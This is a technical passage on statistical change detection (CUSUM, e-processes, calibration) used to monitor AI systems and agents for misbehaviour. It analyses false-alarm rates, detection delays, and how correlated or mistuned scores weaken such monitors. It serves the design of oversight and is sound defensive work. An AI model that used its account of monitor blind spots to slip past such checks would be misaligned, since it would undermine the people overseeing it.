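Each reset of the CUSUM starts a new attempt to reach the threshold. On average it takes at least $e^h$ attempts, and each lasts at least one step, so the ARL is at least $e^h$. *Beyond boundaries* gives the same kind of limit for tests between several hypotheses and calls such inequalities very imprecise. In the worked example the guarantee is 1,000 steps, less than a sixth of the real ARL. The real ARL is longer because an attempt lasts about two steps on average, and its chance of success is about 1 in 3,400 rather than the 1 in 1,000 that the guarantee allows for, since a successful total usually overshoots the threshold.

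The Shiryaev–Roberts rule, a rival to the CUSUM, shows the effect of overshoot more directly. It adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible onset so far, without taking logarithms, and raises an alarm when the sum R reaches a level A. Gordon and Pollak (1997), in *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes*, use the fact that R grows by exactly 1 per step on average under normal behaviour. The ARL therefore equals the mean value of R at the alarm. This mean is A multiplied by a factor for the overshoot, which is about 1.8 for bell-shaped scores and a signal strength of 1. The CUSUM's factor of 3.2 is the square of this factor, because half of Siegmund's 1.166 corrects for overshoot and half for the resets.

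False alarms become exponentially rarer as the threshold rises only if very large scores are exponentially rare during normal behaviour. If the frequency of large scores falls only as the inverse cube of their size, most false alarms at high thresholds are each caused by a single very large score, and doubling the threshold makes false alarms only about eight times rarer. This cannot happen with log-likelihood ratios, because the likelihood ratio has a mean of 1 during normal behaviour, but it can happen with hand-designed scores.

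### The distribution of false-alarm times

In the worked example, the delay before a true alarm is fairly consistent, with a mean of 14.2 steps and a standard deviation of 6.7. The timing of false alarms varies far more, because it is nearly exponentially distributed when the ARL is long, and an exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean.

Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, explain why. During normal behaviour the running total keeps returning to low values, and each return begins a new cycle that is almost independent of the earlier ones. Every cycle has the same small chance of reaching the threshold, so the number of cycles before a false alarm has the same kind of distribution as the number of lottery tickets a person buys before winning. Their proof uses the distribution of the running total in runs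 that have gone a long time without an alarm. A run that starts from that distribution has the same chance of an alarm at every step until one occurs. The effect of starting at zero instead fades as the threshold rises, and the mean and spread of the time to a false alarm approach the values for an exponential distribution.

With an ARL of 1,980 steps, half of all false alarms come within about 1,370 steps. One normal stream in twenty produces a false alarm within the first 102 steps, and one in twenty runs for more than 5,900 steps without one. A monitor that has run for 5,000 normal steps without an alarm is no more likely to raise a false one soon than a monitor that has just started.

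A long ARL therefore does rule out frequent early false alarms for a CUSUM with a high threshold and independent scores. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the First Exit Time of the Shiryaev-Roberts Diffusion* (2017) reports that Pollak and Tartakovsky's result covers the CUSUM, and concludes that the ARL alone describes the risk of false alarms when it is large, because an exponential distribution is fully determined by its mean.

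The exponential law converts an ARL into a per-run false-alarm rate. For a normal run of N steps,

$$\text{per-run rate} \approx 1 - e^{-N/\text{ARL}}.$$

At an ARL of 1,980, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.05% per step and about 10% in a 200-step run. At the corrected ARL of 6,400, the false-alarm rate per run is 3.1%, so an operator with 1,000 such runs a day would still see about 31 false alarms a day. Lowering the rate to 1% per run requires an ARL of about 19,900 steps. That takes a threshold of about 8.04 and lengthens the mean delay from 14.2 to 16.4 steps.

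The conversion overstates the risk in very short runs, because a total that starts at zero needs several steps to reach the threshold. For a ten-step run at an ARL of 6,400, it gives 0.16%, more than double the true chance. Directly calculating the probability of an alarm by step N is better for short runs. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (Nie and Yue, 2026), a preprint on monitoring complex industrial signals, uses this probability alongside the ARL.

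Exponential false-alarm times also mean that measuring an ARL takes a lot of data. Their standard deviation equals their mean, so an average over 100 false alarms still has a standard error of 10% of the mean. At an ARL of 6,400, collecting 100 false alarms takes about 640,000 normal steps.

### The shortest possible delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, asked how quickly any alarm rule could respond if its ARL has to stay above a chosen value. The answer depends on the divergence D, the average log-likelihood ratio per step after the onset:

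$$\text{worst-case mean delay} \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(\text{ARL})}{D}\,\bigl(1 + o(1)\bigr).$$

The error term $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as the ARL grows. The bound applies to independent observations that have one distribution before the onset and another from the onset onward, with D positive and finite. It covers every rule that uses only past and present observations, including rules designed with exact knowledge of both distributions. The worst case covers every possible onset step and every history before it.

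There is no useful lower limit on delay unless delay is measured in the worst case. For example, a rule that ignores the scores and always alarms at step 500 has an ARL of 500, yet it has no delay if the onset is at step 500.

The bound holds because an alarm rule that reacts to weak evidence after the onset also reacts to the same evidence during normal behaviour. Suppose a rule has an ARL of a million steps, the signal strength is 1, so D is 0.5, and the rule usually alarms within 14 steps of the onset. In 14 steps it collects 7 units of evidence on average, so the scores that trigger the alarm are typically $e^7$, or about 1,100, times as likely after the onset as before it. Normal behaviour would then produce such scores in about one 14-step stretch in 1,100, and the rule would raise a false alarm roughly every 15,000 steps, far more often than its ARL allows. To make false alarms rare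 enough, the rule has to wait until the evidence reaches about ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, which takes 27.6 steps.

The evidence in a single stretch varies around its average, and this variation becomes unimportant only as the required total grows, so the bound holds only in the limit. A rule could also concentrate its false alarms at certain steps and react quickly there, but if its ARL is long, some normal history must contain a point from which the rule is unlikely to alarm soon. In Lorden's worst case, the onset occurs at that point.

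The same ratio appears in Wald's earlier theory of tests between two fixed hypotheses. Roda-Salichs and colleagues write it as $|\ln\alpha|/D$, which is roughly the number of observations a test needs to recognise abnormal behaviour if it is allowed to wrongly reject normal behaviour with a small probability α. In change detection, the reciprocal of the ARL replaces α.

Lorden also showed that the log-likelihood-ratio CUSUM reaches the bound in the limit. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that, at any given ARL, no rule has a shorter worst-case mean delay than this CUSUM with that ARL. Like the bound, the theorem requires independent observations and known distributions. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* extends it to a family of continuous-time processes with independent increments by approximating them with observations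 at equal intervals.

The exact theorem shows that the limiting bound is rough at practical false-alarm rates. For an ARL of 6,400 and a signal strength of 1, ln(ARL)/D gives 17.5 steps, but the CUSUM takes 14.2 steps from a total of zero, which is its worst case. This does not contradict Lorden's result, which leaves out terms that stay constant as the ARL grows. Here those terms shorten the delay by about 3.4 steps. At an ARL of a million, the CUSUM takes 24.2 steps and the bound gives 27.6, so the relative error shrinks slowly. Itkin, in the preprint on hallucinations, applies the limiting bound at an ARL of only 100 tokens, where it is better read as an order of magnitude than as a strict minimum.

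For bell-shaped scores, D is δ²/2, so halving the signal strength roughly quadruples the shortest possible delay. Nie and Yue find the same dependence for a monitor that combines many features of a signal into one score. They measure the separation between normal and changed behaviour relative to the noise in the features, and study an idealised CUSUM that uses the true likelihood ratio. For small changes, its delay and the lower limit on any rule's delay both grow in proportion to ln(ARL) divided by the squared separation.

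The log-likelihood ratio is also the best increment only under one way of weighing false alarms. Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, penalise a false alarm according to how many steps early it comes. In their example, a car engine grows noisy and loses power an hour before it seizes up. A driver would welcome a warning shortly before the failure, even though it would be counted as a false alarm. If the onset comes at random, with the same chance at every step, the best increment under this penalty is approximately the log-likelihood ratio plus a small constant. With a 1% chance of onset per step, the constant is 0.01, which would lower the allowance in the worked example from 0.5 to 0.49.

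### Scores that are not log-likelihood ratios

Most monitors of AI behaviour add up scores from a trained classifier or a hand-made rule, and their designers do not know the true likelihood ratio. The argument for exponential growth still works if the increment Y, the score minus the allowance, can be rescaled to act like a log-likelihood ratio during normal behaviour. The scaling factor is the positive number ω for which

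$$E_0\!\left[e^{\omega Y}\right] = 1,$$

where $E_0$ is the mean under the baseline. A product of the factors $e^{\omega Y}$ then has a mean of 1, just as a product of likelihood ratios does. To first order the ARL is $e^{\omega h}$, so each extra point of threshold multiplies it by about $e^{\omega}$.

After the onset, the mean delay is still about h/μ. Eliminating h gives

$$\text{mean delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{ARL})}{\omega\mu}.$$

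The product ωμ, which Itkin calls the realised information rate, is the rate at which the monitor gathers usable evidence. Itkin proves that this rate cannot exceed D, so in the limit of a long ARL, the delay is at least D/(ωμ) times the best possible delay.

Multiplying the baseline density $p_0$ by $e^{\omega Y}$ gives another probability density, $q$, because of how ω is defined. The lost evidence, D − ωμ, is the mean of $\ln(p_1/q)$ after the onset, which is the divergence between $p_1$ and $q$. A divergence is never negative, so ωμ can be at most D. Itkin reaches the same conclusion through the Donsker–Varadhan formula, a general inequality for divergences.

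The density $q$ also describes how normal scores are distributed during the unusual stretch that leads to a false alarm. Cooper and Meyn derive the same lost rate for more general processes, using their own penalty for false alarms. For a CUSUM with the true log-likelihood ratio, the lost rate is zero because $q$ is exactly the distribution of scores after the onset. However, its false alarms look like true ones. In the worked example, the total climbs by about half a point per step in both cases, so an operator cannot tell them apart by the slope.

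Multiplying every score by ten does not change the rate, because μ becomes ten times larger and ω ten times smaller. The designer only has to rescale the allowance and the threshold. Rescaling cannot recover the evidence a score loses by ranking or spacing the observations differently from the likelihood ratio.

A score reaches the maximum rate if and only if it is a linear function of the log-likelihood ratio, possibly plus a constant, and the allowance is also right. Itkin's theorem gives only the first condition, but its proof requires ωY itself to equal the log-likelihood ratio, and subtracting the wrong allowance leaves a constant error at every step. For example, bell-shaped scores with a fixed standard deviation are always linear in the log-likelihood ratio, but they still lose evidence if the allowance is wrong.

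For scores with other shapes, the midpoint between the two means may not be the right allowance. An example is the monitor that flags 5% of normal actions and 30% of actions after the onset, with each flag scored 1 and each pass scored 0. The midpoint is 0.175, whereas the log-likelihood ratio corresponds to an allowance of 0.146. With the midpoint, ω is 2.47 and μ is 0.125, so the rate is 0.309 instead of the 0.324 available with the log-likelihood ratio. The simpler midpoint rule therefore makes the delay only about 5% longer in the limit.

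A designer can estimate ω from normal runs alone by finding the value that makes the average of $e^{\omega Y}$ equal to 1. Large scores dominate that average, so a small sample can give a misleading estimate. Estimating μ and D also requires examples of the misbehaviour.

### The cost of tuning for the wrong signal

For bell-shaped scores the rate has a simple form. With a baseline mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the increment x − k has a mean of −k before the onset, and ω works out as 2k. The mean increment after the onset is δ − k, so

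$$\omega\mu = 2k(\delta - k).$$

This is largest at k = δ/2, where it equals δ²/2, the full divergence. A monitor tuned for a signal strength of 1 has an allowance of 0.5 and a rate of δ − 0.5. If the real signal strength is 0.6, the rate is 0.1 and the full divergence is 0.18, so the delay approaches 1.8 times the shortest possible as the ARL grows. The density $q$ shows the mismatch, because this monitor's false alarms come from stretches in which scores average 1, while the real misbehaviour produces scores that average 0.6.

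At a signal strength of 0.5 or below, the mean increment is not positive, so the first-order formula no longer applies. The reset still ensures an eventual alarm. The next table compares the fixed monitor with the best one for each signal, both at an ARL of 6,400. The delays include the corrections for the reset and the overshoot.

| Signal strength δ | Rate of fixed monitor | Divergence D | Delay ratio, long-ARL limit | Fixed: mean delay | Best: mean delay | Delay ratio at ARL 6,400 |
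|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | 0.08 | unlimited | 121 | 66 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | unlimited | 65 | 46 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 41 | 34 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.1 | 24.4 | 23.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

At an ordinary ARL, mistuning lengthens the delay much less than the limit suggests. At a signal strength of 0.6, the total often returns to zero, and the reset makes the delay about 40 steps shorter than the first-order formula predicts. The ratio of the delays approaches 1.8 very slowly. Even at an ARL of a million, it is only about 1.4, with mean delays of 85 and 62 steps.

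Signals below the allowance take much longer to detect as the threshold rises. At a signal strength of 0.5, the fixed monitor's mean delay grows with the square of the threshold. For weaker signals, it grows exponentially with the threshold, as does the time to a false alarm. At an ARL of a million, the fixed monitor takes about 510 steps on average to detect a signal of strength 0.4, while a monitor tuned for that signal takes 129.

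Setting the allowance too low usually adds less delay than setting it too high. A designer who tunes for a signal strength of 0.6 would use an allowance of 0.3 and a threshold of about 10.6 to keep the ARL at 6,400. If the real signal strength is 1, the mean delay is then 15.8 steps instead of 14.2. Tuning for 1 when the real strength is 0.6 adds about seven steps to the mean delay.

*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) generalises this to cases where the designer knows only a range of possible changes. If the range meets certain conditions, it contains a least favourable change, and a CUSUM tuned for that change has its longest worst-case delay when that change occurs. For bell-shaped scores whose mean rises by at least 0.6, the least favourable change is a rise of exactly 0.6, so the monitor above has a mean delay below about 34 steps for every change in the range. A wrong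 guess about the signal cannot increase false alarms, because the ARL depends only on the baseline, the allowance and the threshold.

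## Theory: correlated scores and their remedies

The formulas for delay and false alarms assume that each score is independent of the ones before it, but scores from an AI system rarely are. A language model generates each token based on all the text before it, so a difficult topic can raise the scores of a whole paragraph. An agent that fails to open a file often retries several times, and these near-identical attempts get near-identical scores. Errors also carry over into later steps. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) notes that a bad document retrieval can cause a bad tool call, which can then cause a bad final answer. The monitor itself may add correlation. If each score averages the last 20 steps, successive scores share 19 steps.

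Positive correlation makes high scores cluster even when behaviour is normal. A CUSUM built for independent scores counts every score in a cluster as new evidence, although most of them repeat the evidence from the first.

### Long-run variance

The effect on a monitor depends on how much a long sum of scores varies. For n independent scores the variance of the sum is nσ². Correlation changes this, and the long-run variance is the variance per step once the sum is long:

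$$\sigma_L^2 = \sigma^2\,(1 + 2\rho_1 + 2\rho_2 + 2\rho_3 + \cdots),$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between scores $j$ steps apart.

The standard example is a first-order autoregressive score. Each score keeps a fraction φ of the previous score's deviation from the mean and adds fresh, independent noise. The correlation between scores $j$ steps apart is then $\varphi^j$, and the series adds up to

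$$\sigma_L^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}.$$

With φ = 0.5, the long-run variance is three times the ordinary variance, so the mean of 100 such scores is about as precise as the mean of 33 independent ones.

Correlation leaves the mean increment alone, so the Brownian formulas still work if the long-run variance replaces σ². The result is a diffusion approximation, which treats the total as a continuous path and ignores everything about the correlation except its effect on long sums. The ARL becomes

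$$\text{ARL} = \frac{\sigma_L^2}{2k^2}\left(e^{2kh/\sigma_L^2} - 1\right) - \frac{h}{k}.$$

In the worked example (σ = 1, k = 0.5, h = 6.91), a correlation of 0.5 cuts the ARL from about 1,980 steps to about 40. At a signal strength of 1, the simple law without the reset still gives a mean delay of 13.8 steps, but the spread rises from 7.4 to 12.9. Restoring the original ARL requires raising the threshold to about 17.5, which lengthens the mean first-passage time to about 35 steps. The table gives the same approximation for other correlations.

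| Correlation φ | Long-run variance | ARL at h = 6.91 | Threshold for an ARL of 1,980 | Mean delay at that threshold | Spread at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 670 million | 2.7 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1,980 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 280 | 9.8 | 19.5 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 40 | 17.5 | 35 | 20.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 7 | 42.8 | 86 | 56 |

Even a correlation of 0.2, which is hard to see in a plot of the scores, makes false alarms seven times as frequent.

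Because of the reset, delays alone can hide the damage from correlated scores. At the old threshold of 6.91, the CUSUM alarms after 8.4 steps on average when φ is 0.5, compared with 11.8 for independent scores, and its spread is 5.8 steps instead of 6.0. The total swings more widely, so it crosses the threshold earlier, including when nothing is wrong. Once the threshold is raised to restore the original ARL, the mean delay is 29 steps and the spread is 15.6.

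Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms less when scores are correlated. Each extra point multiplies the ARL by a little under three if scores are independent, but by only about 1.4 if φ = 0.5. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 14 steps to the mean delay instead of 4.6.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. High scores tend to precede low ones, so the swings cancel and the total stays closer to its average path. A monitor that ignores negative correlation therefore gives fewer false alarms than its designer expects, but takes longer than necessary to raise an alarm. An extreme case is a score that measures the change in some internal reading of the model from one step to the next. These changes add up to the last reading minus the first, so the long-run variance is zero. However, a permanent jump in the reading raises only one score, so there is no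 lasting signal either.

The long-run variance depends on the correlations between scores at all distances, not just between neighbours. If each score is an equal mixture of fresh noise and the previous step's noise, neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5 and scores two or more steps apart have none. The long-run variance is then 2σ², whereas it would be 3σ² if the correlation halved with each further step. For an average of the last $w$ independent scores, the long-run variance is $w$ times the ordinary variance, or 20 times for a 20-step window. But averaging 20 scores also makes the ordinary variance 20 times smaller than that of a single score. The two effects cancel, so a CUSUM of window averages is as noisy in the long run as a CUSUM of the original scores.

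A mixture of slow and fast variation is easier to misjudge. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) studies an autoregressive process with added random error, which plausibly describes an AI score that depends partly on the difficulty of the task and partly on chance. If half the variance comes from an autoregressive component with φ = 0.8 and the other half is independent noise, neighbouring scores have a correlation of only 0.4. A designer who treated this as a simple autoregressive score would calculate a long-run variance of 2.3, but the true value is 5.

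### Classical results on correlated charts

Quality engineers met this problem in the 1970s, when automatic sensors began to take measurements close together in time. Johnson and Bagshaw studied how long CUSUM charts run before an alarm when the data follow a first-order autoregressive process or a first-order moving-average process, in which each value shares noise only with its neighbours. *Modified Mixed Exponentially Weighted Moving Average-Cumulative Sum Control Charts for Autocorrelated Process* reports their conclusion that the CUSUM is not robust to departures from independence. The article also says that even mild correlation can cause standard charts to give constant false alarms or respond slowly to real changes.

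Later work replaced the approximation with more accurate calculations. The 1997 study computed ARLs numerically, by solving an integral equation and by dividing the possible values of the total into a finite set of states, and provides tables for designing charts. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* derives an approximate formula for a related chart by treating its total as a correlated random walk between two barriers. The lower barrier turns the walk back, like the reset, and the upper barrier ends it, like the threshold.

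Correlation also changes the shortest possible delay. Lorden's bound, ln(ARL) divided by the divergence D, assumes independent scores. In 1998, Lai extended such bounds to dependent data by replacing D with the long-run growth per step of the log-likelihood ratio. Saha and Ramdas (2026) note in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that this rate must be positive.

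For a bell-shaped autoregressive score whose mean rises by δ standard deviations, the rate is

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}.$$

With φ = 0.5 and a signal strength of 1, the rate of usable evidence is 1/6 per step, a third of the value for independent scores. At an ARL of 1,980, the limiting bound on the delay rises from about 15 steps to about 46. The ordinary CUSUM with a raised threshold has the same evidence rate, because correlation divides ω (the factor that sets how fast the ARL grows with the threshold) by three and leaves μ unchanged. In the long-ARL limit, no rule can improve on it for this kind of change. Most of the extra delay therefore arises because correlated scores contain less evidence per step, and a better way of adding them up cannot remove it.

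### Where the variance correction fails

Replacing σ² with the long-run variance assumes that the alarm takes much longer than the correlation lasts. Over short stretches, this correction exaggerates the noise. With φ = 0.5, the variance of a sum of $n$ scores is $3n - 4(1 - 0.5^n)$. Over 20 steps this is 56, close to the 60 that the correction gives. Over five steps it is 11 instead of 15, and for a single score it is 1 instead of 3.

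The ARL of 40 steps is too low because of this error and because the calculation treats the sum as a continuous path. Siegmund's adjustment for discrete steps, used with the long-run standard deviation of 1.73, raises it to about 94. The true value is higher still, because the adjustment ignores the smaller noise over short stretches, but it remains far below the 6,400 steps that the same adjustment gives for independent scores. The calculation fails at φ = 0.8. The table gives an ARL of 7 steps, but scores seven steps apart still have a correlation of 0.21, so the sum has not had time to reach its long-run behaviour. Itkin found that the correction also overshoots on real token streams.

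A different failure occurs when the correlation never fades within a run. Suppose each task adds a constant offset to otherwise independent scores with unit variance, and the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks. Over 14 steps, the independent noise contributes 14 to the variance of the total, and the offset contributes $0.09 \times 14^2$, or about 18. The offset's contribution grows with the square of the number of steps, so the long-run variance is infinite and cannot be used to set a threshold. An estimate from short runs would still be finite, and therefore misleading.

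### Monitoring prediction residuals

One remedy is to remove the predictable part of each score before adding the scores up. The designer fits a model to normal runs, predicts each score from the earlier ones and monitors the residual, which is the actual score minus the prediction. For an autoregressive score, the residual is $x_t - \varphi x_{t-1}$. If the model is right, the residuals are independent during normal behaviour, and the formulas for independent scores apply to them.

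Alwan and Roberts proposed charts of this kind in 1988, and *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* compares them with ordinary Shewhart and exponentially weighted charts.

The drawback is that the prediction also absorbs part of the signal. If φ = 0.5 and the mean jumps by 1 at the onset, the first residual after the onset rises by the full 1, because the prediction is still based on a normal score. From the next step onwards, the prediction includes half of the increase, so later residuals are raised by only 0.5. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.87, so the signal strength is 1.15 at the first step and 0.58 afterwards.

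At an ARL of 1,980, the diffusion approximation puts the residual monitor's mean delay at about 35 steps, the same as for the ordinary CUSUM with its raised threshold. The first residual after the change adds about as much as three later ones, which shortens the delay by about two steps. Residuals help more with a large change, which a single-score test can catch at the onset, than with a small, lasting one.

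The residual monitor and the ordinary CUSUM with a raised threshold both depend on a good estimate of φ. An estimate from 100 normal scores has a standard error of about 0.09. If the designer estimates 0.5 and the true value is 0.59, the ARL of either monitor is about 660 steps instead of 1,980.

A simpler method is to score only every few steps. With φ = 0.5, scores five steps apart are nearly independent, which makes them easier to analyse. But the monitor then collects evidence at about 0.09 per step instead of 0.17, so the alarm takes almost twice as long.

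### Markov likelihood ratios

A monitor can also keep the original observations and change the increment. In a Markov process, the next observation depends on the past only through the current one. If the designer knows the transition probabilities before and after the onset, the correct increment is

$$z_t = \ln\frac{q(x_t \mid x_{t-1})}{p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})},$$

where $p$ describes normal transitions and $q$ describes transitions after the onset. Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025), in *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels*, note that the CUSUM of these increments is asymptotically optimal, meaning that it reaches the shortest possible delay as the ARL grows.

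In the earlier example of a monitor that flags 5% of actions before the onset and 30% after it, a flag adds 1.79 to the total and a pass subtracts 0.31. Suppose that flags cluster. In normal runs, the monitor flags 3% of actions that follow a pass and 43% of those that follow a flag, which still makes 5% overall. After the onset, it flags 20% of actions that follow a pass and 53% of those that follow a flag, which makes 30% overall.

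| Previous action | Current action | Increment |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Flag | +1.90 |
| Pass | Pass | −0.19 |
| Flag | Flag | +0.22 |
| Flag | Pass | −0.20 |

The first flag in a cluster adds slightly more evidence than before, but each further flag adds very little because repeated flags are also common in normal runs. The evidence per step is 0.16, half of what independent flags would provide.

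Ignoring the clusters would cause many more false alarms here. At a threshold of 6.91, the monitor built for independent flags alarms after four flags in a row. Such a run would begin about once in 170,000 normal actions if flags were independent, but it begins about once in 440 when they are clustered.

For richer observations, the transition probabilities are usually unknown. Chen and colleagues avoid calculating the likelihood by training a neural network to learn how the log-density of the next observation, given the current one, varies with the next observation's value. Their monitor adds up a quantity derived from the network and capped at a fixed size. This quantity is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. In a simulated ten-dimensional process that changed at step 120, an uncapped version of the monitor raised the alarm 16 steps later.

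They prove that the ARL grows at least exponentially with the threshold and the delay about linearly. Both results require Doeblin's condition, which is roughly that the influence of the process's starting point fades at a guaranteed rate, whatever that point was. An agent that can enter a loop and never leave it would violate the condition.

The false-alarm bound depends on constants that measure how quickly the process's dependence on its past fades. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these constants are generally unknown and hard to estimate. In their experiments they set the combined constant to 2.05 times the largest possible increment, but the definition in their theorem makes it at least four times that increment. The curve they plot as a lower bound on the ARL is therefore fitted and not guaranteed to hold. The method also needs sample transitions from after the change, which for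 an AI monitor means recorded examples of the misbehaviour.

### Thresholds from whole normal runs

The simplest remedy is to set the threshold from the peak totals of complete normal runs, as Dubey does. Any dependence between the steps of a run already affects its peak, so the designer does not need to model it.

With enough runs, this comes with an exact guarantee. Suppose there are 99 calibration runs, and the monitor alarms only if a new run's peak exceeds all of theirs. If the new run is normal and comes from the same source, each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. In general, for $n$ calibration runs and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest peak, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not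 change their joint distribution, but steps within a run can depend on each other in any way.

Opoku and Banahene apply the same idea to agents that retrieve documents and call tools. ToolChain-CRC gives each step a risk score $S_j$ between 0 and 1 and combines these into a run score, $1 - \prod_j (1 - S_j)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this is a cumulative total without an allowance, and it grows even in harmless runs. Twenty steps with a risk of 0.05 each give a run score of 0.64. The method then sets the highest run-score cutoff that keeps accepted failures rare in the calibration runs. With 99 calibration runs and a target of 5%, it can accept at most four that failed.

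The guarantee covers missed failures rather than false alarms, so calibration needs labelled failures as well as normal runs. The guarantee limits the share of all runs that are both accepted and faulty. If the system accepts only a fifth of its runs, a 5% limit still allows a quarter of the accepted runs to be faulty.

Whole-run calibration uses up data quickly because even a 200-step run supplies only one peak. The threshold also fits only runs like those in the calibration set. A threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate in 50-step runs gives roughly 4% in 200-step runs. Runs on the same task may resemble each other more than runs on different tasks, in which case the designer should treat the task as the unit of calibration.

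The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 runs and the threshold at the highest peak, the false-alarm rate averages 1%, but it is above 3% for one calibration set in 20. An operator who calibrates once and uses the threshold for months may want more certainty.

### Learn-then-Test calibration

Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses this problem by choosing the threshold through a series of hypothesis tests. For a monitor that should alarm in at most 1% of normal runs, with 95% confidence, it works as follows.

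1. The designer lists candidate thresholds from the highest to the lowest before looking at the calibration runs.
2. For each candidate, the hypothesis to reject is that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 1%.
3. The designer counts the calibration runs in which the monitor would have alarmed at that threshold. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few alarms if the true rate were exactly 1%, which comes from the binomial distribution.
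4. Testing starts at the highest threshold, where false alarms are rarest, and moves down as long as the p-value is at most 5%. It stops at the first candidate that fails.
5. The monitor uses the lowest threshold that passed.

Testing many candidates does not increase the chance of a mistake here, as it normally would, because the order is fixed in advance and testing stops at the first failure. The designer can adopt a threshold that is too low only if the first unsafe candidate on the list wrongly passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

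The procedure needs at least 299 normal runs, since with fewer, a set of runs with no false alarms could occur more than 5% of the time even if the true false-alarm rate were 1%. With 1,000 runs, it accepts a threshold that at most four runs exceed, whereas the simpler peak method allows nine. The stricter limit makes false alarms about 2.25 times less frequent, but it also delays true alarms. In the worked example, the added delay is about 1.6 steps if scores are independent and about 5 steps if φ is 0.5. The binomial calculation requires the runs to be independent and to come from the same source as future runs, which is a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability.

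### E-processes and Ville's inequality

E-processes account for dependence at every step instead of correcting for it afterwards by calibration. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 under normal behaviour, whenever the observer decides to stop. The simplest example is the product of likelihood ratios.

By Ville's inequality, if the monitor alarms when the e-process reaches 1/α, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, however long the monitor runs. As with a product of likelihood ratios, if more than a share α of normal runs reached that level, the average at the alarm would exceed 1, which the definition of an e-process rules out.

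*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains e-processes as betting. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and at each step stakes all of it on what will happen next. The bet is fair if it cannot increase the wealth on average under any probabilities that the model of normal behaviour allows.

In their example, an agent moves along a line, and a move to the right succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip is fair because the average multiplier is at most 0.995, which it reaches at a success rate of 85%. If wind from the left raises the success rate to 95%, log wealth grows by about 0.045 per rightward move on average. The wealth then takes about 67 such moves to reach the alarm threshold of 20, which corresponds to α = 5%.

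Steps may depend on each other, but each bet must be fair given everything that has happened so far, not just on average over normal behaviour. In the example with clustered flags, a bet based on the overall flag rates multiplies the wealth by 6 after a flag and by 0.74 after a pass. This bet would be fair if every normal action had a 5% chance of a flag. But directly after a flag the chance is 43%, which raises the average multiplier to 3, so a cluster of flags on normal actions can quickly make the monitor's wealth large.

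An e-process therefore requires a trustworthy description of what normal behaviour looks like after each history. The method of Kurečka and colleagues requires upper and lower limits on the probability of each next observation, or similar constraints. They prove that, given such a model, for every monitor with a valid false-alarm limit, some betting monitor alarms no later on any run. They tested several designs on 925 monitoring problems from 23 environments, and a mixture of many bets detected mismatches sooner than existing monitors did. Such limits are harder to obtain for language-model agents. E-valuator, a monitor that judges agent runs as they unfold, applies the same theory to scores from a separate verifier.

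A single e-process that starts at the first step is slow to detect a late change. If 60 rightward moves succeed at a normal rate of 75% before the wind starts, the logarithm of the wealth falls to about −9.5. The monitor then needs about 280 windy moves, instead of 67, to raise the alarm. The CUSUM solves this problem with its reset.

### Lifetime guarantees and ARL guarantees

E-detectors solve this by starting a new e-process at every step and adding them all up. Under normal behaviour, each process averages at most 1, so the sum after $t$ steps averages at most $t$. Raising an alarm when the sum reaches $b$ therefore gives an ARL of at least $b$. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule is the version that uses likelihood ratios. The CUSUM uses the largest term instead of the sum, so it cannot reach $b$ sooner and has the same guarantee.

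A lifetime guarantee, which comes from Ville's inequality, limits the chance that the monitor *ever* raises a false alarm, so some normal streams never produce one and the ARL is infinite. A monitor with a finite ARL, by contrast, will eventually raise a false alarm on every normal stream. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, recommend lifetime control where a false alarm would have unacceptable consequences, and ARL control where occasional false alarms are tolerable.

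Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors guarantee more than an ARL. If monitoring stops at some step σ, then

$$P(\text{false alarm by step } \sigma) \;\le\; \frac{E[\sigma]}{b},$$

even if the stopping step depends on what has happened in the run. This suits agents, whose runs end when they finish or give up. If normal runs last 100 steps on average, a level of 10,000 keeps the false-alarm rate per run at or below 1%. The exponential law for false-alarm times gives a similar figure, but it depends on the scores being nearly independent from one cycle of the total to the next.

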